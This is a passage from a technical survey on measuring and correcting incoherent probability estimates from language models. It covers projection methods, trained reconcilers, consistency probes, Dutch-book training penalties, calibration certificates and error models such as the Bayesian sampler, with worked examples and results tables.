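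### What to report beside the score

A reader needs the following information to interpret a degree of incoherence:

- *The full procedure*, including the prompts, the model version, the reasoning setting and the way questions were divided between sessions.
- *A separate score for each rule*, with the mean and the share of large losses as well as the median. Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall median of 0.024 gave no hint of its median of 0.472 on Russian negations.
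- *The spread of the answers.* A histogram is enough to reveal a model that answers 0.5, or 0.99, to everything.
- *The effect of rewording.* In tests of three small models, Imel and Qi found that the gap between a claim and its complement was two to ten times the change produced by a paraphrase. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, two wordings of the same complement differed by 0.060 for Jev, almost as much as its negation gap of 0.064, so part of that gap may be sensitivity to wording.
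- *Missing answers.* Dragonevskiy's filter removed 27% of the cases for SmolLM3-3B, and the remaining cases may be easier ones. Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question whenever a model refused or returned an invalid answer.
- *A margin of error.* Potash found average gaps of 0.12 in log odds for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.21 for Grok 4.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The calculation should also allow for questions that share a source of error. Andrews and Sarkar resampled whole dates for this reason, because two stocks observed on the same day are not independent.

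## Correcting a language model's incoherent probabilities

Developers can correct a language model's incoherent probabilities by adjusting the numbers after the model states them, reading different numbers from the model's internal state, or training the model to give coherent answers.

### Projecting the stated answers

Projection needs only a model's answers and a matrix of worlds, not access to the model itself. Dragonevskiy tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 206 pairs of linked questions about real facts. Some pairs contained a claim and its negation, and others contained two paraphrases of one claim. Projection raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on the negation pairs but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on the paraphrase pairs.

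The second result may seem to contradict the dominance theorem, by which the nearest coherent credences have a lower total penalty in every world. For pairs like these, Dragonevskiy's projection is the same as the Euclidean one, so the theorem does apply and the total Brier penalty must have fallen on every incoherent pair. But accuracy counts only whether an answer is on the right side of 0.5. In both of these invented examples, the claim is true:

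| Pair | Stated | Corrected | Right answers | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.35 | 1, then 2 | 0.370, then 0.245 |
| Two paraphrases | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.45 | 1, then 0 | 0.625, then 0.605 |

Projection changes the number of right answers only when the two answers in a pair imply opposite verdicts on the claim. Both answers then take the verdict of whichever was further from 0.5, so accuracy rises if the more confident answer is usually right, as it evidently was for negations. The drop in accuracy on paraphrases amounts to fewer than 14 of the 412 answers, so it may be due to chance.

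*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) applied Euclidean projection to systems that send different parts of a question to different language models. In one case, four models each estimated the chance that one particular sector would produce the largest US stock-market launch of an AI start-up in 2026, without knowing about the other sectors. Their estimates summed to 2.50. Across 1,876 sets of linked questions, projection clearly improved the Brier score for negations, conjunctions and lists of exclusive outcomes. Three attempts to have language models avoid or repair the incoherence themselves failed, including one that asked another model to combine the answers.

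For disjunctions the gain was only 0.0027 and could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the small gain to questions whose recorded outcomes violated the assumed logical relations. The dominance theorem requires the actual outcome to be one of the listed worlds. Suppose a tester treats "the treaty is signed by June" and "the treaty is rejected by June" as complements, and a model gives each 0.3. Projection raises both to 0.5. If the talks continue past June, neither event has happened, and projection has increased the total Brier penalty from 0.18 to 0.50.

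### Using the reasons behind the answers

Projection treats every answer as equally trustworthy unless the user supplies weights. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now 0.05 too high.

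Their alternative is a "reconciler", a smaller language model that reads the forecaster's answers to about seven related questions together with its reasoning for each. They trained it to reduce three things: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the violations of the probability rules, and the distance from the original forecasts. The next table compares it with simpler corrections of the same GPT-5.1 forecaster, on 1,587 questions that the reconciler had not seen in training:

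| Correction | Brier score | Sum-to-1 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the answers coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Reconciler without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% |
| Reconciler that reads ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% |

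The dominance theorem covers the total penalty on all the related questions, but the table shows the score on the original question alone. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee even the 2.8% gain from projection.

In the last three rows, the reconciler without the forecaster's reasoning improves accuracy only about as much as projection does. But it loses almost no accuracy when it is given no related questions, or when its training doesn't penalise incoherence. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from rereading the reasoning, combined with training on real outcomes, while the related questions and the penalty seem mainly to make the answers coherent.

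### Normalising over alternative answers

A question such as "When was this actor born?" has no ready list of worlds. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model produce the alternatives itself:

1. The model answers the question and then generates several other plausible answers.
2. In separate sessions, it states its confidence in each one.
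3. A small program that detects entailment and contradiction reduces the weight of answers that repeat each other or are compatible with the main answer.
4. The confidence in the main answer is divided by the weighted total, unless the total is below 1.

If a model gives 0.6 to a birth year of 1980 and 0.6 to 1990, each becomes 0.5. The method assumes that the model has coherent underlying confidences and that seeing a claim in the prompt inflates all the related ones by the same factor.

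Dividing by the total and projecting can give different results. Confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in three exclusive answers sum to 1.5. Division gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, while Euclidean projection subtracts the same amount from each and gives 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03. If the first answer is correct, division raises the total Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, whereas projection is guaranteed never to raise it, whichever answer is correct.

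Normalising still worked well in practice, lowering Qwen3-8B's Brier score on trivia questions from 0.242 to 0.190. Averaging the normalised confidence with the share of sampled answers that agreed with the main one lowered the score further, to 0.155. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that the total confidence was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. An answer is therefore more likely to be wrong when the total is large, and dividing by the total reduces confidence most in those cases.

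### Probes that look for coherent credences

A model's stated answers may differ from what its internal state encodes, for instance when a prompt contains false statements and the model goes along with them. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to extract the model's own view without telling it which claims are true. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The probe reads the model's state once for a claim and once for its negation, which gives two values, x and y. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

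(x + y − 1)² + min(x, y)²

averaged over many claims. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) calls the two terms the consistency loss and the confidence loss. Without the second, a probe could score perfectly by returning 0.5 for everything. With it, values of 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01.

The consistency term is twice the squared Euclidean distance from (x, y) to the coherent set. If x + y = 1 + e, the term is e² and the squared distance is e²/2.

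Because the term measures distance from a coherent set, Hess and Levine extend the method by replacing the term with the distance for any set of events. They propose training on several linked events, such as two claims, their conjunction and their disjunction. Each event can have several wordings, and each layer of the model can have its own probe. Disagreement among the values assigned to one event then adds to the distance.

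With more than two values, the confidence term also needs a replacement. One proposal is to penalise the entropy of the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the corrected values. Another is to measure distance by KL divergence, which may make a separate term unnecessary. Suppose a probe would give p for a claim and 1 − p for its negation without noise, but its weighted sums have independent random errors of variance S². Hess and Levine calculate that the expected incoherence is about S²p(1 − p)/2. This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so noise alone makes training favour probabilities near 0 or 1. If the model is really uncertain, the probe will therefore tend to exaggerate the model's confidence.

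A probe can also achieve a perfect score without tracking truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that a probe can do this by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If the probe returns 1 for the claim and 0 for its negation when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, both terms of the loss are zero.

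Linked events would rule out many such features, because a feature based on word counts won't follow the rules for conjunctions. But they can't rule out features that do follow the rules of logic. For example, if the model's state encodes what a consistent but mistaken character would say, a probe that reads this also has zero loss on every event set.

The probe's values are also poor measures of confidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* points out that, with a linear probe, only the overall size of the weights determines how confident the values are. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) compared probes on two parts of an older question-answering model: the encoder, which processes the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. The encoder probe gave more confident values but was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for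 the decoder probe.

### Guaranteed loss as a training penalty

The third option is to change the model so that its answers are coherent from the start. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can't ensure this, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the authors in a body of text assert a claim and half deny it, and an author's style correctly indicates their group 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is written in one style and 0.2 when it is written in the other. An opponent can exploit the gap for a guaranteed profit of $0.30 per dollar staked.

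The model gives conflicting answers about the same claim when the user writes in different styles. These answers are correct as predictions of the text, because style is evidence about the author, but they are incoherent as credences about the claim, because a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Training has to compare answers across styles to remove the conflict.

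Some earlier work suggested that training improves coherence. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), self-training made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent (Betz and Richardson, 2023). Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training didn't target those checks.

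Andrews proposes using the guaranteed loss per dollar of total stake as a training penalty. A program generates a set of events whose logical relations it knows, asks the model for the probability of each, and solves a linear programme to find the Dutch book that maximizes this loss. The penalty doesn't depend on which events occur, so the supply of training problems is unlimited. A second model could search for event sets on which the first does badly, and each event could appear in several wordings. If the loss on a set of answers is zero, those answers would pass any other coherence test.

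The best Dutch book also shows which answers to change. If the opponent's best stake on a proposition is s, raising the model's credence in it by a small amount d raises the guaranteed loss by about s × d. Training therefore lowers the model's credence where the opponent sells it tickets and raises it where the opponent buys them. The penalty has the same swamping problem as the measure, so within each event set it usually acts only on the worst conflict. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the largest stake instead of the total stake would correct all the conflicts at once.

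Andrews and Sarkar instead suggest training models to reason across related events before answering, because asking about all the events together made answers more coherent.

### Runs that became coherent and uninformative

Dragonevskiy ran a version of this training on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Four runs taught the model true and false facts in the usual way. Four others used the same material but added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by exploiting inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two formats.

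On new questions, the median loss on negation pairs was 0.237 before any training, 0.331 after ordinary training, and 0.003 after training with the penalty. Learning facts without the penalty therefore made the model less coherent. But the penalty lowered average accuracy on new facts from 86% to 79%, and on questions that required chaining comparisons from 95% to 70%.

The averages hide a split between the runs. One run was coherent and as accurate as the models without the penalty, while two others did no better than chance on the chained questions. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse:

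- Every credence moved to about 0.5.
- The credences became extreme and consistent with each other but lost their connection to the truth.

The penalty can't prevent either form, because both are coherent. Once a model reaches one, the bettor has nothing to exploit, so the penalty doesn't push the model away from it.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on each claim in the betting pairs that was known to be true or false. The penalty did not apply to claims about invented things, because 0.5 is a reasonable answer to them. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the betting penalty and kept the version of the model from each run that did best on separate validation questions. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance. Of the other two, one narrowly missed it and one got clearly worse. Accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% for ordinary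 training.

A later ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed, left out the bettor and kept the Brier penalty:

| Training | Negation loss (median) | Loss across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone more than halves the negation loss, because it pushes a claim and its negation towards opposite truth values. It doesn't reduce conflicts between formats, so the improvement on those comes from the bettor.

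The results partly carry over to other models and wordings. The training worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. On that model, a negation phrase that never appeared in training had a median loss of 0.005, far below the 0.126 for ordinary training but well above the near-zero loss for the phrase used in training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs with adjusted weights did not collapse, which is encouraging, but that is too few runs to establish that the problem is solved.

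In another test, a small neural network replaced the exact bettor. It could choose among four real Dutch books and four decoys whose supposed logical relation was false, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real ones. Such a bettor could be useful for ordinary text, where no one has listed the logical relations, but all of Dragonevskiy's tests used sentences built from templates.

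Dragonevskiy presents these results as evidence that training does more than projection, which made the original model's answers coherent but didn't reliably make them more accurate. The comparison gives training an advantage, because the trained models also learned from labelled facts. A fairer test would project the answers of a model that had learned the same facts without the bettor.

### What a score near zero can hide

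After any of these corrections, a low incoherence score is weaker evidence of quality. Projection makes the score zero by construction, and a model trained to lower the score can do so in unwanted ways. A few other measures detect the main failures.

*The spread of the answers* reveals a model that assigns 0.5 to every question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure this spread as the share of question pairs that receive different confidences, which is 0 if all the confidences are the same and 1 if they all differ. On the trivia questions, it was 0.67 for Qwen3-8B's original confidences and 0.998 after the full correction.

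The tester can't distinguish knowledge from baseless certainty by spread alone, so they also need to measure *accuracy on questions with known answers*. The Brier score is better for this than the share of right answers, because it penalises a confident error more than a hesitant one.

For questions with no certain answer, the tester can use problems whose probabilities can be calculated exactly. *Probability Contracts* (2026) calculates them by enumerating the possible outcomes, and measures both the errors that differently worded answers share and the losses from acting on those answers. If the correct probability is 0.3 and a model answers 0.7 in every format, the answers agree but are all off by 0.4.

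Finally, *new wordings and formats* test whether the coherence extends beyond the questions used in training, as the unfamiliar negation phrase did for Phi-3.5-mini.

### What coherence can show about calibration

Testing accuracy requires known outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, studies what a model's answers alone can reveal about its calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Kato's certificates are proven lower bounds on the calibration error.

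If a model is calibrated, its average credence in each type of event equals the frequency of that event. Frequencies are always coherent, so a calibrated model's average credences must be coherent too. Suppose a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.2 on average over many cases. The frequencies sum to 1, so the two average credences must be off by at least 0.2 in total, or an average of 0.1 each, whatever the outcomes were. The sum doesn't determine how the error divides between the two credences, and either one could account for all of it.

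Incoherence in individual cases is weaker evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a claim is true in half of all cases, and a model always assigns it the correct value, 1 or 0, but always assigns its negation 0.5. The two credences sum to 1.5 or 0.5, so they are incoherent in every case. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated on both the claim and its negation, because the claim is always true when the model assigns it 1 and never true when it assigns it 0, and the negation is true half the time.

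The degree of incoherence can therefore overstate what a tester can prove. Kato gives an example with four equally common pairs of answers:

| Claim | Negation | Distance of the sum from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average distance is 0.375, or 3/16 per answer. But if the answers about the claim are always right, the negation is true half the time when the model says 0.50, always when it says 0.75, and never when it says 0.25. The model is then off by 0.25 in half the cases, on only one of the two questions, so its average error is 1/16 per answer. Kato proves that no pattern of outcomes would give a lower figure, so the answers alone establish only that the average calibration error on the separate questions is at least 1/16.

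Rounding the answers or changing them very slightly can make this bound jump. To prevent this, Kato limits how quickly the bettor's stakes may change as the model's answer changes, which gives a more stable bound that is never higher than the original. In a study of four prediction systems, including the commercial system Jev, on two data sets, all seven certificates that Kato computed were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato left out the eighth combination of system and data set because it didn't meet the standard set for a pilot test.

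A certificate of zero means only that the answers don't disprove calibration. A model with coherent answers always gets zero, even if those answers are unrelated to the truth. Projecting a model's answers onto the nearest coherent probabilities would therefore reduce every certificate to zero, even if the calibration error remained large, so testers should calculate certificates from the original answers.

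## Whether the incoherence is noise around coherent credences

Finding the coherent credences nearest to a model's stated ones is a way to estimate its underlying credences if the stated ones are coherent credences plus random error, but the result can be far from the underlying credences if the error is systematic.

In this invented example, the underlying credences in a claim and its negation are 0.60 and 0.40:

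| Error | Stated credences | Sum | After Euclidean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| both answers 0.05 too high | 0.65, 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| only the first answer 0.10 too high | 0.70, 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| first answer 0.10 too high, second 0.10 too low | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70, 0.30 |

Projection removes error that the two answers share and keeps error that moves them in opposite directions. Independent random errors contain equal amounts of both, so projection halves their variance, as averaging two measurements would. Averaging over repeated questions reduces the random error that remains. The systematic error in the last row remains however many times the questions are repeated, and it can't be detected from the sum.

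Whatever the kind of error, Euclidean projection always brings incoherent answers closer, in total squared distance, to the coherent credences behind them. The proof that projection lowers the Brier score relied only on each world's truth values lying in the coherent set, and the underlying credences lie there too. How much error remains after projection depends on the kind of error.

### Reconciling fallible measurements

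Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare an incoherent person to a surveyor. Measured angles and distances rarely fit plane geometry exactly, so the surveyor uses the laws of geometry to improve the measurements. An incoherent person can likewise use the laws of probability to improve their credences.

Their "internal" approach assumes that a person has coherent probabilities which elicitation distorts. The investigator tries to estimate them from the person's answers, much as a test theorist estimates a candidate's true score from an observed one. In the "external" approach, the investigator treats the answers as evidence and updates their own coherent probabilities. If it has rained on only half the days when a forecaster gave rain a probability of 2/3, the investigator reads the next "2/3" as 1/2. This can correct a known bias, but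 it requires a record of how the answers relate to events. Projection uses only the answers and their logical relations, so it can recover a person's credences only if the errors are of a suitable kind.

Surveyors can also repeat their measurements and average them. Lindley and colleagues point out that this rarely works for beliefs, because people remember what they said before. A language model in a new session doesn't have this problem. But averaging across sessions removes only the errors that vary between sessions.

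### Errors that projection handles well

If the errors in the answers are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the coherent credences that make the observed answers most probable are the ones closest to those answers in Euclidean distance. Euclidean projection therefore gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the underlying credences.

Hess and Levine's result about reported frequencies, such as the two people's rain records, has a similar form. If answer qᵢ is the proportion of wᵢ independent trials in which an event occurred, the proof takes three steps:

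1. If the event's true probability is pᵢ, the number of occurrences follows a binomial distribution. Apart from terms that don't involve p, the logarithm of the probability of all the answers is the sum of wᵢ[qᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].
2. Subtract the same sum with each pᵢ inside the logarithms replaced by qᵢ. The subtracted sum is fixed by the data, so this doesn't change which p is best.
3. The result is minus the sum of wᵢ f(qᵢ, pᵢ), where f is the binary KL divergence. Maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising the weighted KL divergence with the stated value first. ∎

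The two error models give slightly different corrections. One of the three authors of the 1978 report estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death, and the four numbers summed to 0.95:

| Cause of death | Stated | Normal errors | Counted trials, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart failure | 0.33 | 0.3425 | 0.3456 |
| cancer | 0.27 | 0.2825 | 0.2840 |
| other disease | 0.23 | 0.2425 | 0.2427 |
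| not natural | 0.12 | 0.1325 | 0.1277 |

The Euclidean correction adds 0.0125 to each credence. The KL correction adds an amount proportional to p(1 − p), because a proportion based on a fixed number of trials varies most when the true probability is near 0.5.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about where the answers come from:

- Each answer is an unadjusted proportion, without rounding or any pull towards a typical value.
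- The trials behind different answers are independent. Two answers that draw on the same misleading article share an error.
- The tester knows the relative numbers of trials, which serve as the weights.
- A single probability function governs all the events.

A language model's forecast of a one-off event, such as an election, is not based on actual trials. The assumptions fit better when a tester asks a yes-or-no question 100 times and records the share of "yes" answers. But that share estimates the model's chance of answering "yes", and these chances need not be coherent across questions.

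### The Bayesian sampler

The Bayesian sampler is a model of human judgment in which coherent underlying probabilities produce answers that are incoherent even on average. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people judge an event's probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how often the event occurs. With so few cases, the raw proportion would often be 0 or 1, so people adjust it using a prior expectation about probabilities in general.

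If the event occurs in S of N imagined cases, the reported probability is

(S + β)/(N + 2β)

where β measures the strength of the prior. The effect is the same as adding β imaginary cases in which the event occurs and β in which it doesn't. If the underlying probability is P, the average report is

[N/(N + 2β)] × P + β/(N + 2β)

This pulls every answer towards 0.5, more strongly when N is small or β is large. Zhu and colleagues assume that people imagine fewer cases for "A and B" than for A alone, because each case takes more work to check. The pull is therefore stronger for conjunctions.

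Suppose β is 1, and a person imagines eight cases for a single event but only two for a conjunction. The average report is 0.8P + 0.1 for a single event and 0.5P + 0.25 for a conjunction:

| | "warm" | "rainy" | "warm and rainy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average report | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.325 |
| Euclidean projection of the reports | 0.66 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
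| Reports with the formula inverted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The underlying probabilities are coherent, but the average reports give "warm and rainy" a higher probability than "rainy". Projection reduces the total squared error by only 15%, and it moves "rainy" from 0.26 to 0.293, further from the underlying probability of 0.2. Inverting the formula recovers the underlying probabilities exactly. For a single event, this means subtracting 0.1 from the average report and dividing by 0.8. For the conjunction, it means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5.

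The inversion requires the right constants, which a tester can estimate by asking questions with known probabilities and fitting a straight line to the answers, provided the same line holds for the other questions. For a single report, inversion returns only the raw proportion S/N, which for two imagined cases is 0, 0.5 or 1. These proportions are noisy and often incoherent, but Hess and Levine's theorem describes exactly such data. Under this model, it is best to invert the reports first and then project the resulting proportions by KL divergence, weighting each by its number of cases.

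A rival theory by Costello and Watts, "probability theory plus noise", produces the same average reports as the sampler. Instead of a prior, it assumes that each remembered case has a probability d of being misread, so that an occurrence counts as a non-occurrence or the reverse. The average report is (1 − 2d)P + d, which matches the sampler's if d = β/(N + 2β). Random misreading of individual cases can therefore produce a systematic error in the answer. The two theories differ mainly on conditional probabilities.

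On both theories, the distortion shifts the average reports for a claim and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions. The averages still sum to 1, so a negation test can't detect the distortion.

### The 2024 test on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for the same distortion in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events. Half described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The others were mostly political or economic, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union.

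For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". They then combined the answers into eight identities, sums that equal zero for any coherent credences. The sampler's average error depends on how many more terms an identity adds than it subtracts. With the same number of imagined cases for every question, and d = β/(N + 2β), the predictions are:

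| Example of an identity | Added minus subtracted terms | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2d |

People's answers follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models. The larger model in each family had smaller deviations from zero.

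A model that answered 0.5 to everything would show the pattern too, with averages of 0, 0.5 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths therefore also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1 to see how much the answers varied. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The variance was greatest for answers that averaged near 0.5 and smallest near 0 and 1. The sampler predicts this inverted U, because its variance is N × P(1 − P)/(N + 2β)². The larger models' answers varied less and were pulled less towards 0.5.

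The inverted U is weak evidence for the sampler, because answers that must lie between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is near either end. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the sampler from probability theory plus noise. They prefer the sampler because predicting the next word can be described as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. But the derivation of that description assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not be true of words.

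They also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable next word. Incoherence was only slightly lower than at temperature 1, so random word choice was not its main source.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers never changed over five sessions, Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness is not the main cause of its incoherence. This stability also counts against a small number of imagined cases, because with eight cases and β at 1, reports of an event with probability 0.3 would have a standard deviation of 0.13. Raising the number of cases, N, to 800 and β to 100 would keep the same pull towards the middle and make the variance 100 times smaller. The pull is therefore compatible with stable answers, but a small sample can't be its cause.

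### Errors that survive rewording

An answer that stays the same each time a question is repeated can still change when the question is reworded. Potash measured how much rewording changed the gap between the direct answer and the one rebuilt using the law of total probability. Some items came in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

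Potash treats each gap as a persistent part, which is the same for all three wordings of an item, plus noise with variance σ². The spread of the three gaps gives an estimate of σ². The average of the three still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so Potash subtracts that amount from the mean squared average. The square root of what remains is the typical size of the persistent part. The figures are in log odds:

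| Model | Noise from rewording | Persistent part | 95% interval for the persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

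GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26, but most of GLM's was noise that averaging over wordings would reduce. Gemini's gaps were more persistent, so asking again would not remove them. For four of the seven models, the persistent part of the gap was clearly above zero.

The persistent errors mostly differed in size and direction from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't correct them. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. Such errors look random across many questions, but asking the same question repeatedly can't average them out.

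The intervals are wide because the estimates come from only 57 items. The three wordings are also very similar, so some errors that persist across them might change with a different language or answer format.

### Writing the likeliest answer

There are two arguments that some incoherence follows from how language models work. Goldstein gives the first in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers and then writes one of them. The likeliest answer to "How likely is A?" may differ from the average of the possible answers, and only the averages are sure to be coherent.

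In Goldstein's example, A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its confidence among three coherent views:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The first view gives the most likely answer about A and about B. But the other two views both give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight of 0.6 makes that the most likely answer. The three written answers are incoherent, with a guaranteed loss of $0.40 on stakes of $3, or $0.13 per dollar staked. A person unsure which view was right would report the weighted averages, which are coherent.

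Whether this incoherence is noise depends on how the model chooses its answer. If it always gives the most likely answer, the error is systematic and repeating the question doesn't reduce it. If it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, single answers are incoherent, but their long-run averages are 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Goldstein says that random choice makes a model even less coherent, which is true of single answers but not of averages.

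The argument doesn't show that every language model must be incoherent. A model that gave nearly all its probability to "21%", "25%" and "46%" on the three questions would still be predicting words, and its answers would be coherent. A model that reasons in writing can also calculate the average before it answers. Goldstein's general result applies only when the most likely view has a weight below one half, and Goldstein argues that training pushes models towards such uncertainty.

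Repeated answers can test for this mechanism. If no answer to a question has a probability above one half, five randomly chosen answers will all agree at most one time in 16. GPT-OSS-120B's answers almost always agreed, so for most of its questions, one answer evidently had a probability above one half. The mechanism may still matter for models whose answers vary more. A tester could check by comparing the most common answers with the average answers to see whether only the averages are coherent.

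### Predicting authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that a perfect predictor of text by authors who disagree answers differently depending on the style of the question. If half the authors assert a claim, half deny it, and an author's style matches their group with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the predictor's answers in the two styles differ by ρ. In the earlier example, the answers were 0.8 and 0.2, so ρ was 0.6.

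Within either style, the predictor's answers are a weighted average of two coherent sets of credences, so they are coherent. A test that uses only one style will detect no incoherence.

This error is systematic, but projection can still estimate something definite, namely the share of authors who assert the claim. Suppose each author's style matches their group 80% of the time:

| Authors who assert the claim | Answer in first style | Answer in second style | Euclidean projection | KL projection, coherent value first |
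|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

KL projection recovers the share exactly because it averages the log odds, and the two styles shift the log odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. Euclidean projection gets the second case wrong. Both projections depend on the two styles being used equally often. With three questions in the first style and one in the second, Euclidean projection would give 0.65 instead of 0.50.

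The theorem is correct, but there is little evidence that it explains the incoherence of actual models. Dragonevskiy found that the small models tested gave different answers in different formats, but doesn't count this as a test of the theorem. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model contradicted itself most about mountains and rivers, where authors rarely disagree, so a lack of knowledge is a more likely cause.

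A direct test would add invented claims to a model's training text, vary how closely style tracks opinion, and check whether the gap between styles grows with ρ.

### Observations that separate noise from bias

Random and systematic errors can both produce a high rate of violations, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. If "rainy" and "warm and rainy" have the same underlying credence and independent random errors from the same distribution, the conjunction will get the higher number about half the time. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that differences between answers to separate questions include variation between calls. The paper therefore measures the average signed difference, in which independent errors cancel.

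Several other observations are more informative than a violation rate:

- *The average sum for many negation pairs.* Random errors with an average of zero leave it close to 1. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, which summed to 0.74 on average in the study by Li and colleagues, must therefore contain a systematic error.
- *How fast the gap shrinks with repetition.* If the errors are independent, averaging ten runs should cut the average gap by about 68%. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster achieved only a 42% reduction in its sum-to-1 violations, which suggests that some of the error was persistent.
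- *The sum for a longer list of exclusive outcomes.* If every answer is pulled towards 0.5 as in the sampler, the probabilities of k outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, sum to 1 + (k − 2)d. With d at 0.1, that is 1 for two outcomes and 1.8 for ten. Jev's probabilities for three labels sum to 1.14, as they would with d at 0.14. But the same excess also appears in its negation pairs, where the sampler predicts none, so Jev's error is of a different kind.
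- *Problems with known probabilities.* If a plot of the answers against the correct values has a slope below 1, the answers are pulled towards the middle. If they scatter evenly around a line with a slope of 1, the error is mostly noise.
- *The direction of differences between formats.* If one style or language gives higher answers to the same claim every time, averaging within that format won't remove the difference.

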